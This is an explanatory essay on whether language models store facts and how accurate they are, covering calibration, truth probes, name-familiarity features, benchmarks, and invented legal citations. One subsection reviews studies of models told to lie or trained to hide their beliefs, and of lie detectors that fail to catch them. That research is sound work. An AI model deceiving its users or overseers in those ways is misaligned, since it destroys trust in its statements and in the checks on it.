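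| Median share of letter pairs in the story that were on the list | Ordinary story | List shown, ordinary story requested | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Showing the model the list had a small effect, but telling it to use the list had a very large one. These figures exclude text around the story, such as the model's reasoning. Qwen3 with reasoning off showed the same pattern. Llama hardly used the pairs, and its stories in the new language did not differ reliably from those it wrote after only being shown the list.

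In another group, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version of the instructions also said that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where verbs that occur close together are usually related. With this added instruction, all five set-ups chose less similar verbs but also marked fewer verbs correctly.

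The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems, with about 15 rules to apply at once. In one, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the ending would change the meaning. Every set-up came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but an answer that jumbled pieces of the prompt could do that too. A second translation task removed that shortcut by requiring symbols that didn't appear in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen3 sometimes produced the exact answer.

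An exact answer under so many rules is very hard to explain as stitching together familiar sequences. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large training collections for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. Their results are good evidence against what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, that surface statistics can explain everything an LLM does. The results don't bear on the claim that LLMs lack communicative intent, and Zimmerman and colleagues say they haven't shown human-like understanding or even reasoning.

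The evidence is weakest for the kind of model the original parrot argument was about. Llama, the only model without post-training, showed some rule-following on the easier tasks but none on the second translation. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that models learn the abstraction in pretraining and need later training to bring it out, but later training might create some of it. The five set-ups differ in too many ways to settle this. The paper is also a preprint that covers only the first part of the project, and a copying error left two of the three versions of one story prompt identical. None of the models is new, so their failures are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

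The tasks also don't settle whether the weights store facts, because a model can apply a new grammar rule correctly and still have memorised *1984*.

### What courts and regulators decided

Copyright law has forced judges to decide whether weights contain copies. Cooper and colleagues write that authors tend to call LLMs giant copying machines, while technology companies reply that the weights hold only "statistical correlations". Each description is true of some works in some models. If a model contains a copy of a book, the model itself might infringe copyright, even if nobody gets it to output the book, and a court could in principle order the model destroyed. But authors would find it harder to sue as a large group if a model had memorised some members' books and not others'.

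Lin suggests asking whether a particular output is verbatim or nearly so, rather than whether LLMs memorise in general. A Munich court did roughly this in November 2025, in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts but reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court rejected this. It held that the lyrics were in the weights, and that keeping them there was a reproduction under copyright law even though they existed only as numerical values. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining didn't cover such memorisation. The judgment was open to appeal.

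A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but found that this model wasn't one, because it didn't store the photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal that point.

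The rulings apply different laws to different kinds of model, and they also rest on different findings of fact. In the Munich case, the model had output lyrics almost word for word, while the London court found that the model stored no copies. A finding about one model and one set of works is therefore a poor guide to the next case. A company that showed that its model hadn't memorised most books would still have to answer claims over any that the model had memorised, such as *Harry Potter*.

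In data protection, the question is whether LLMs store personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that they don't. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns it into statistical relationships, so merely storing a model doesn't process anyone's data. It added that people could still exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The argument from tokens is weak, because Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the sentences of *Harry Potter*, which were also broken into tokens.

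In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious. It said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that authorities should consider case by case how likely it is that someone could extract a person's details. It is easy to extract a well-known politician's details from almost any chatbot, but the model may hold none about a private person mentioned once on an old web page.

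## Whether models can tell what they know from what they guess

A system that only produced plausible text would treat a true statement and an equally plausible false one the same way. If an LLM represents the two differently internally, and that difference affects what it writes, this is evidence that it does more than produce plausible text.

### Asking models how sure they are

The simplest test compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports this test on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights. It starts with lettered multiple-choice questions, because the probability a model gives each letter directly measures its confidence. The largest models were well calibrated, so an option they gave 70% would be right about 70% of the time. However, accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when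 "none of the above" replaced the last option, and even the largest model seldom chose that option when it was correct.

Good calibration on such questions is weaker evidence against the plausible-language view than it may seem. Most quiz answers in the training text are right, so a model that predicts quizzes well will assign sensible probabilities to the options. A model can also be calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model is perfectly calibrated if half of its answers are right and it gives each one 50% confidence.

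Kadavath and colleagues therefore had models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, a second prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true. With no worked examples in the prompt, the probability of "true" usually stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, the judgements were reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Models of every size were better at judging a smaller model's answers than their own, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

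Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. For example, a model asked for the third president of the United States might answer Thomas Jefferson twice and name three other presidents once each. Invented answers vary more than remembered ones, so some of a model's self-knowledge may just be information about how much its answers vary.

In their most direct test, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times labeled "I know" and ten times labeled "I don't know". The table shows the chance that a model gave a higher score to a question it could usually answer than to one it usually couldn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

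| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The scores from trivia training carried over unevenly to other tasks, where they were often badly calibrated. They also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, although the training had used only bare questions. The model may have learned which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones it could answer itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, but the effect was small. Most of the apparent self-knowledge in this experiment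 could therefore be a good sense of how hard questions are.

### Confidence after post-training

Those results come almost entirely from base models, but people use assistants. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after RLHF and found them badly overconfident. They corrected most of this by dividing the models' scores by 2.5, a setting known as temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 99% to 86% and one of 90% to 71%. The adjustment keeps the options in the same order, so RLHF had mostly just exaggerated the models' confidence. They warned that heavier training might do harm that this adjustment can't undo.

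Most recent work finds that post-training makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) considers two possible causes, the training itself and the chat format that developers usually introduce with it, and concludes that the training is the root cause. Asking a model to state its confidence in words gave similar results to reading its probabilities. As a remedy, the paper proposes presenting the model's answer as though the user had written it, then asking the model how likely it is to be right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. Who wrote an answer doesn't affect whether it is true, so at least part of this confidence doesn't reflect knowledge.

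*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that, in every language tested, calibration was worse after training on example instructions. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty in each example, reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy.

Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their post-trained versions on sorting messages by what the writer wants. It measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Post-training widened the gap in five pairs and narrowed it in three. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap fell from 0.220 to 0.085. This is a reason to doubt that post-training harms calibration in general, but it doesn't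 show that post-training is harmless, because the task is narrow and a model that is usually wrong but never confident also gets a small gap.

An overconfident assistant may have lost information about its own reliability, or it may still have that information but not use it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation. It identified a direction of internal activity in base models that correlates with confidence, then shifted the activity of the post-trained versions along that direction. Their stated confidence changed accordingly in all three model families, so post-training had evidently not erased the direction, although it was stronger in some models than in others. On mathematics problems, this steering also improved calibration.

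These comparisons require both the base model and the finished assistant, so they mostly cover models with public weights. They are weak evidence about the newest commercial systems, whose developers may also have changed how they reward models for declining to answer.

### Reading truth from the network's activity

A model's stated confidence is itself generated text, so some researchers instead examine the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. At each layer, the activations for one token form a long list, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers use linear probes to look for a direction in this space that separates true statements from false ones.

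Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their probes from simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They recorded the activations at the full stop, where the network seems to gather information about the whole sentence. If μ<sub>T</sub> is the average of these points for true statements and μ<sub>F</sub> the average for false ones, the direction is

θ = μ<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>F</sub>

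and a new statement with activations x counts as true if θ · x is above a threshold. They tested this on Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

Earlier probes had separated true sentences from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that the probes might be detecting something that correlates with truth in the examples, rather than truth itself. One set of probes failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe that detects truth should work as well on "Paris is not in Germany" as on "Paris is in France".

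Marks and Tegmark designed their statements with this objection in mind. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words in the two larger models. In the 13-billion-weight model, however, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to that for "smaller than" statements, which suggests that the model represented something narrower than truth. In the 70-billion-weight model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along the same direction.

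Marks and Tegmark also tested whether truth could be separated from likely wording. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated strongly (0.85) with the probability that the 70-billion-weight model gave the text. For the same statements with "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. They then built a probe from text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. This probe did well where true statements were also likely, but worse than chance on some sets where they were unlikely. The truth probes must therefore have detected more than how likely the words were. For these simple statements, this is good evidence against the claim that a model represents only plausible text.

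A probe might still find information that the network holds but never uses. To check, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false statements and asked the model to label them "TRUE" or "FALSE". Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The size of the effect is

(D<sub>shifted</sub> − D<sub>false</sub>) / (D<sub>true</sub> − D<sub>false</sub>)

An effect of 0 means the change did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The effect was 0.85 in the 13-billion-weight model and 0.81 in the largest when the direction came from statements about cities and their negations. Subtracting the direction from true statements had effects of 0.97 and 0.95, respectively.

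Those are large effects, but a direction built from likely and unlikely text containing no facts also had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13-billion-weight model and 0.68 in the largest. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. The test statements were about Spanish words, where truth and likely wording had a correlation of 0.95, so this experiment separates the two much less cleanly than the probes do. A repeat with negated statements would have been more convincing.

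### Truth, common belief and lies

Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial facts, so they could not separate truth from what people commonly believe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes built from simple statements also work on logical variations and short questions and answers, but the same concern applies. A model learns from what people write, so its "truth direction" probably reflects the overlap between fact and accepted opinion. Testing the probes on popular myths would distinguish the two. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around human misconceptions, but only when the model was given the possible answers, and a calibrated model can still assign a high probability to a myth.

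If the probes track common belief, the simplest version of the plausible-language view is still wrong, because the network distinguishes what people generally accept from what is likely to come next in a sentence. But the model would then have no independent way to detect when people are mistaken.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a valid probe should label a statement neither true nor false if the model could not have learned the answer from its training data and can only guess. A probe that confidently sorts a stranger's possible birthdays into true and false is measuring something other than what the model knows. The paper also argues that shifting the model's activations along the supposed truth direction should have a precise effect. If the shift makes the model more likely to write an unrelated word such as "elephant", the direction represents more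 than truth.

Probes have done worse at catching models that write falsehoods on purpose. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three LLMs playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tried failed, especially at separating the same character's right and wrong answers. This makes it harder to generalise from the experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues, in which a probe still marked a character's false claims as false.

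*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes one way a probe can fail even though the truth is still readable from the activations. If the model gives the answer its instructions prescribe in every example used to build the probe, and that answer is always related to the truth in the same way, no probe built from those examples can separate the prescribed answer from the truth. Because the problem is in the examples, a different set might reveal the truth signal.

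*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) provides the best evidence on large recent models. It tested four lie detectors on 31 models with public weights, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hide what they believed, the two detectors that used activations and the one that used output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% across lies and honest answers, partly because the models had been chosen for having beliefs that showed in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support highly confident claims about what a model believes. Large models do seem to contain signals related to truth, but researchers can't yet rely on a probe to read them in an unfamiliar situation.

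### Likely words and possible events

"Plausible" can mean that a sentence is likely as text, or that the event it describes could happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind, using sentences about events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. For each pair of categories, they averaged the difference between language models' activations at the final full stops. They used these average differences as directions to sort sentences from other collections.

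In models with between 2 and 13 billion weights, the directions distinguished the categories at least as well as the probability of the whole sentence did. They also worked on sentences designed to mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense, though "microscope" fits the topic. Replacing "microscope" with "traveler" makes the sentence possible but unexpected. Sentence probabilities were systematically wrong for such pairs. Results for models with fewer than 2 billion weights were mixed.

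The directions also matched human judgement. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and gave these examples from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

| What someone is about to do | Share of people who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
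| Go without sleep for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Go without sleep for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Go without sleep for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The internal directions distinguish five hours without sleep from five years, a difference that barely shows in the sentence probabilities. Lepori and colleagues also shifted the internal states of two small models along these directions during text generation. Given "Someone fed the child with a", one model normally suggested a spoon or a bottle of milk. When shifted towards the impossible, it produced "new song" and "video game". Other continuations were less clearly impossible, and Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

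Researchers have separated how likely a wording is from whether the event it describes is possible and, in simple statements, from whether it is true. This doesn't help much with Kalai's birthday, because every date is plausible both as wording and as an event, and there is no common belief about which one is right. To avoid inventing a date, a model needs some signal about whether it has learned the fact.

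### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal of roughly this kind in the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

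Ferrando and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers looked for features that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four types. The features that did this best were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". As a check, they tried 283 songs released after the models' training ended, and the features for unknown names were active more often.

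To find out whether the features affect the output, they changed the activations x at the name and at the end of the question to

x + αd

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the smaller chat model declined almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Turning up the known-name feature had a smaller effect on refusals overall, but it could produce an invention. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and with the feature turned up it made up an answer.

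This is stronger evidence than a probe gives that the model uses the signal, because changing the signal changed what the model wrote, and the experiment included random features for comparison. But the pushes were around twice the normal size of the activations, so they don't show how much the feature contributes in ordinary use. The removal experiment is better evidence of that. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

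Part of the mechanism seems to involve some attention components that normally carry details about a name to the point where the answer begins. They attended less to unknown names, and turning up the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to famous ones. The features came from the base model but controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training apparently gave an existing signal a new use, which supports the view that pretraining alone can teach a network something about the limits of its memory.

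The signal affected the model's answers about itself much less. The model leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, and steering changed the answer only slightly.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error when the model did answer a question. In an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion weights, they found a feature that is active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the feature alone would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A warning based on this feature would still miss many wrong answers and flag many correct ones.

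### How a refusal fails

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declines to answer by default. The features that mark the text as a conversation with an assistant feed directly into features for being unable to answer, and the model initially treats names as unfamiliar. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress this default, and other parts of the network supply "basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, Claude declined to answer until they injected a signal of familiarity, and then it began to hallucinate, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*.

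The same failure can happen without any interference. A model may have seen a researcher's name often enough to recognise it without learning the titles of her papers. The familiar name then suppresses the refusal. The model still has to produce a next token, and the likeliest text after such a question is a title in the right field, so it writes one with no sign of doubt. Anthropic found some evidence that this happened when Claude named a paper by a particular author. DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai would fit this pattern, since he is a published researcher whose birthday is hard to find, but nobody appears to have traced those answers inside the model.

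On this account, a model confidently invents answers because its test of knowledge is crude. It can recognise a person's name without knowing the particular fact it was asked for. If so, asking about a moderately well-known person may be riskier than asking about a complete unknown, whose name wouldn't stop the model from refusing. Anthropic's researchers were unsure whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a reasonable guess based on the name. They presented cases where their method had worked and acknowledged many others where it hadn't.

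Small models may work differently. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke the direction behind refusals into features and found that most concerned style, such as hedges, apologies and official-sounding politeness. Only one feature produced the opening word that triggered a refusal, and none marked an invented answer. The missing marker isn't strong evidence against Anthropic's account, in which a model invents an answer when its refusal is switched off, without a separate signal for invention. But the results suggest that some of what looks like a model recognizing what it doesn't know may be learned patterns of how refusals usually begin.

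Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, and the other experiments on familiar names used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The evidence for newer commercial systems comes mainly from their behaviour. GPT-5-mini, for example, was right far more often on the SimpleQA questions it chose to answer than on the extra ones it attempted when told to guess. It must be responding to some difference between the two groups, but its scores don't show whether it is recognising a familiar name, judging how hard the question is, or detecting that the particular fact is missing.

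## How often the answers are true, and which uses that supports

How accurate current LLMs are depends on how obscure the questions are, whether the model can search or has the source text in its input, and how often it declines to answer, so no single figure describes their accuracy.

### Answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is one of the newest closed-book tests. It has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and models can't use tools. A wrong answer loses one point, the same penalty that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA.

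Artificial Analysis publishes a net score N, an accuracy C and a "hallucination rate" H, which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't right. If W is the percentage of questions answered wrongly, then

N = C − W and H = W/(100 − C)

so any two of the published figures give the rest. On 1 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong.

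| AA-Omniscience v1.1, rounded | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Right, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

Fable gives more right answers than Carbon, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the two models score the same when a wrong answer loses about 0.54 points. Carbon is therefore the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is presumably true of most serious uses.

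Most of the points Gemini 4 Carbon missed were on questions it didn't fully answer, and only about 5% of its responses were wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes its score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable, which is fair if "reliable" means able to answer. Gemini 4 Argon does better than Carbon on what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, at 4%, although the article's headline calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. But Argon isn't among the top three for net score, so it can't have got more than about 49% of the questions right.

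A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on an older version of the questions was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. It got 53% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it must have got about 41% wrong. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the older questions. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so Carbon's 54 on that version understates the progress, if anything.

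For now, there is good evidence that developers have not inflated their models' scores by training them on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

### Common and obscure subjects

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three closed-book tests was 76% (the closed-book part of FACTS), 71% (SimpleQA) and 53% (the first version of AA-Omniscience). Google DeepMind (2025) describes FACTS, a set of tests, as containing "trivia style" questions. Most of the difference in accuracy presumably comes from the questions, since many more people write about the subjects of trivia questions than about the finer points of commercial law.

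Two experiments published in 2023 measured how a model's accuracy varies with how common a fact is or how popular its subject is. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects, while retrieval helped most with unpopular ones.

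Current models would do much better at every level of popularity, so the percentages are out of date. Accuracy probably still rises with popularity, because a model has few chances to learn a fact that few documents mention. Repeating the Kandpal experiment on a 2026 model would be useful, but the developers of the leading models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count the documents.

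A model that gets 95% of common questions right and 35% of obscure ones will score 80% on a test in which three-quarters of the questions are common and the rest are obscure. That average can mislead a genealogist who asks only about obscure people.

### Answers with search

In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both the closed-book and search parts of FACTS, scoring 78.93% and 85.56%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The gap of about seven points between each model's two scores doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the two parts use different questions. GPT-4's improvement on FreshQA is clearer evidence of that benefit, though much older.

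A system built for one kind of source can do better than a general chatbot. Lin cites PaperQA2, which finds and reads whole scientific papers. When it answered questions about the research literature, it was right 85.2% of the time. PhD-level experts got 73.8%, with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. This too is an older result, and it covers a field where the sources are mostly good.

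Answers drawn from the open web are often untrue. In December 2024 a Google AI Overview described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with a plot and a release date. The programmer Simon Willison traced the details to a website where fans post ideas for films that don't exist, and noticed that the release date had passed four months earlier (Willison, *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*). Some of his readers objected that this wasn't a hallucination, since the model had accurately summarised the page it was given. Willison agreed about the model but still blamed the product for failing to detect an unreliable source.

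Neither a better memory nor a stricter rule about keeping to the sources would have helped with *Encanto 2*. Mike Caulfield, who writes about how to check claims online, suggests that users ask a second question, such as "What is the evidence for and against this being a real photo?" This makes the system search the web again for more sources. In his example, Google's AI Mode first repeated common misinformation about a photograph, then reached the right answer.

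Search can also fail when the source is good. In May 2026 *The New York Times* corrected an article that had quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had presented a summary of his views as a quotation, and the reporter hadn't checked it. The summary may have been fair, but he never said those words. The Munich case was a more serious failure of the same sort, because Google's summaries made claims that none of the linked pages contained.

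Readers can catch such errors by opening the linked page and looking for the claim, but links don't help them find omissions. Willison made this criticism of OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes long reports from dozens of web pages. A reader can check every reference in the report and still not learn about an important fact that the searches missed.

### Answers from supplied text

A model doesn't always score higher when the answer is in its input. On the part of FACTS that supplies a document and requires answers to rely on it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, lower than its 76.4% from memory. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same part, although Gemini 3 Pro did better across the whole suite.

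The comparison isn't fair, because the test on supplied text is harder to pass. A trivia question has a short answer with one fact to get right, while a response about a document may run to several paragraphs and fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. The scores do show that a newer and generally better model can be worse at keeping to a document.

GDP.pdf is a harder test of the same ability. Artificial Analysis gives models 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of PDFs and marks their answers against 1,275 criteria. A model attempts each task five times, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra passed on 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%.

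Those pass rates are low partly because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task, and tasks have nearly 13 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion with probability q, independently of the others, it would pass a typical task with probability q<sup>12.75</sup>. A 31% pass rate would then require a q of only about 0.91. The criteria surely aren't independent, and some may concern completeness or the quality of the reasoning, so 91% isn't an accuracy rate. But the calculation shows how a model can be right about most points in a long document and still seldom produce an answer without errors.

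### Assistants in ordinary use

Benchmarks have answer keys, but most conversations don't. For those, researchers have to ask people who know the subject to judge the replies.

The largest such study of news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer was accurate, attributed claims to the right sources, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

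| EBU and BBC study | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problems with sources | 31% |
| Major problems with accuracy | 20% |

The 45% figure counts answers with a significant problem of any kind, though many people repeated it as though nearly half of the answers were false. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, which is still a high rate. Problems with sources were more common, and they largely explain why Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Some errors came from outdated information, as when ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death.

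The study used the free versions available in late May and early June 2025, before the release of GPT-5, so its figures are a poor guide to a paid assistant in late 2026. The judges also worked for broadcasters, which have an interest in how assistants use their journalism, so they may be stricter about attribution than an ordinary reader, though they also know more about the news than most people.

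Results in medicine are similar. In an April 2026 study in *BMJ Open*, researchers put 50 questions to five chatbots, and experts judged half of the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. The share was 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI, according to LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*. If every chatbot answered the same questions, the other two must have averaged about 45%. The answers were best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

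Several of the questions invited a bad answer. One asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for cancer, when the right response is to reject the premise. The researchers complain that the chatbots seldom refused such questions or added adequate warnings. Such questions are a reasonable test of safety, because patients do ask them, but the finding that half the answers failed doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong about medicine in general. "Problematic" covers incomplete answers as well as false ones.

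LBC doesn't name the model versions, but they were probably from 2025, given how long journals take to publish. The researchers conclude that chatbots "do not reason or weigh evidence", but grading their answers can't establish that. Poor reasoning also wouldn't explain why the same chatbots did better on vaccines than on nutrition. A more likely explanation is that health authorities have written a great deal about vaccines, while writing about diets contains a lot of bad advice.

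### Invented legal citations

The best-known cases of misuse involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Language models are especially unreliable at recalling legal citations. A citation consists of the parties' names, a volume, a page, a court and a year, so a model that has seen thousands of them can easily write a convincing one. But most details of any particular case are rare in the training data, so the model may get them wrong. Asking the same model to confirm the citation provides very little extra evidence, because the second answer comes from the same weights as the first.

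The *Avianca* case was in newspapers around the world, and Willison admits he expected it to deter other lawyers, but it didn't. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of cases in which a court has found that someone relied on material invented by AI. It listed 116 cases from 12 countries on 25 May 2025, 20 of them from that month, and 168 by 3 July, an increase of more than one a day. Those counts are over a year old, and the total is presumably far higher now.

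The database only records cases in which someone was caught, so it doesn't give an error rate. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and filings that used AI without trouble. More cases could mean that more people use AI, that courts have become better at spotting fabrications, or both.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford analysed the database in October 2025 and found that people representing themselves, rather than lawyers, accounted for most of the American cases. Many of them can't afford a lawyer and may not have access to a good legal database. Also in 2025, a trial judge issued an order that relied on invented cases, and an appeal court set it aside.

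Courts have responded with rules that require people to disclose or certify their use of AI. Lin rightly objects that some cover "AI use" in general rather than the risk of invented sources. Such rules apply to a lawyer who uses a model only to correct her spelling, which poses no danger to the court. They may miss a lawyer who copies a false citation from a colleague's AI-written memo, because she may not think she used AI. Requiring every filer to confirm that she has found and read each cited case would catch invented citations, whether a person or a model made them up.

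Other professions have the same trouble with references. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its 440,000 Australian dollar fee for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used generative AI, and the corrected version changed citations, reference list entries and the summary of a court case. Deloitte maintained that the findings were unaffected. That may be true, but a reader who can't trust the references can't easily check. In medicine, LBC mentions earlier research that checked over 500 references written by ChatGPT, ScholarGPT and DeepSeek. Just 32% of them were accurate, and nearly half were wholly or partly made up.

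At least one benchmark now treats such errors as courts do. According to Artificial Analysis, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which tests models on legal work, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every criterion.

### What developers ask of their models

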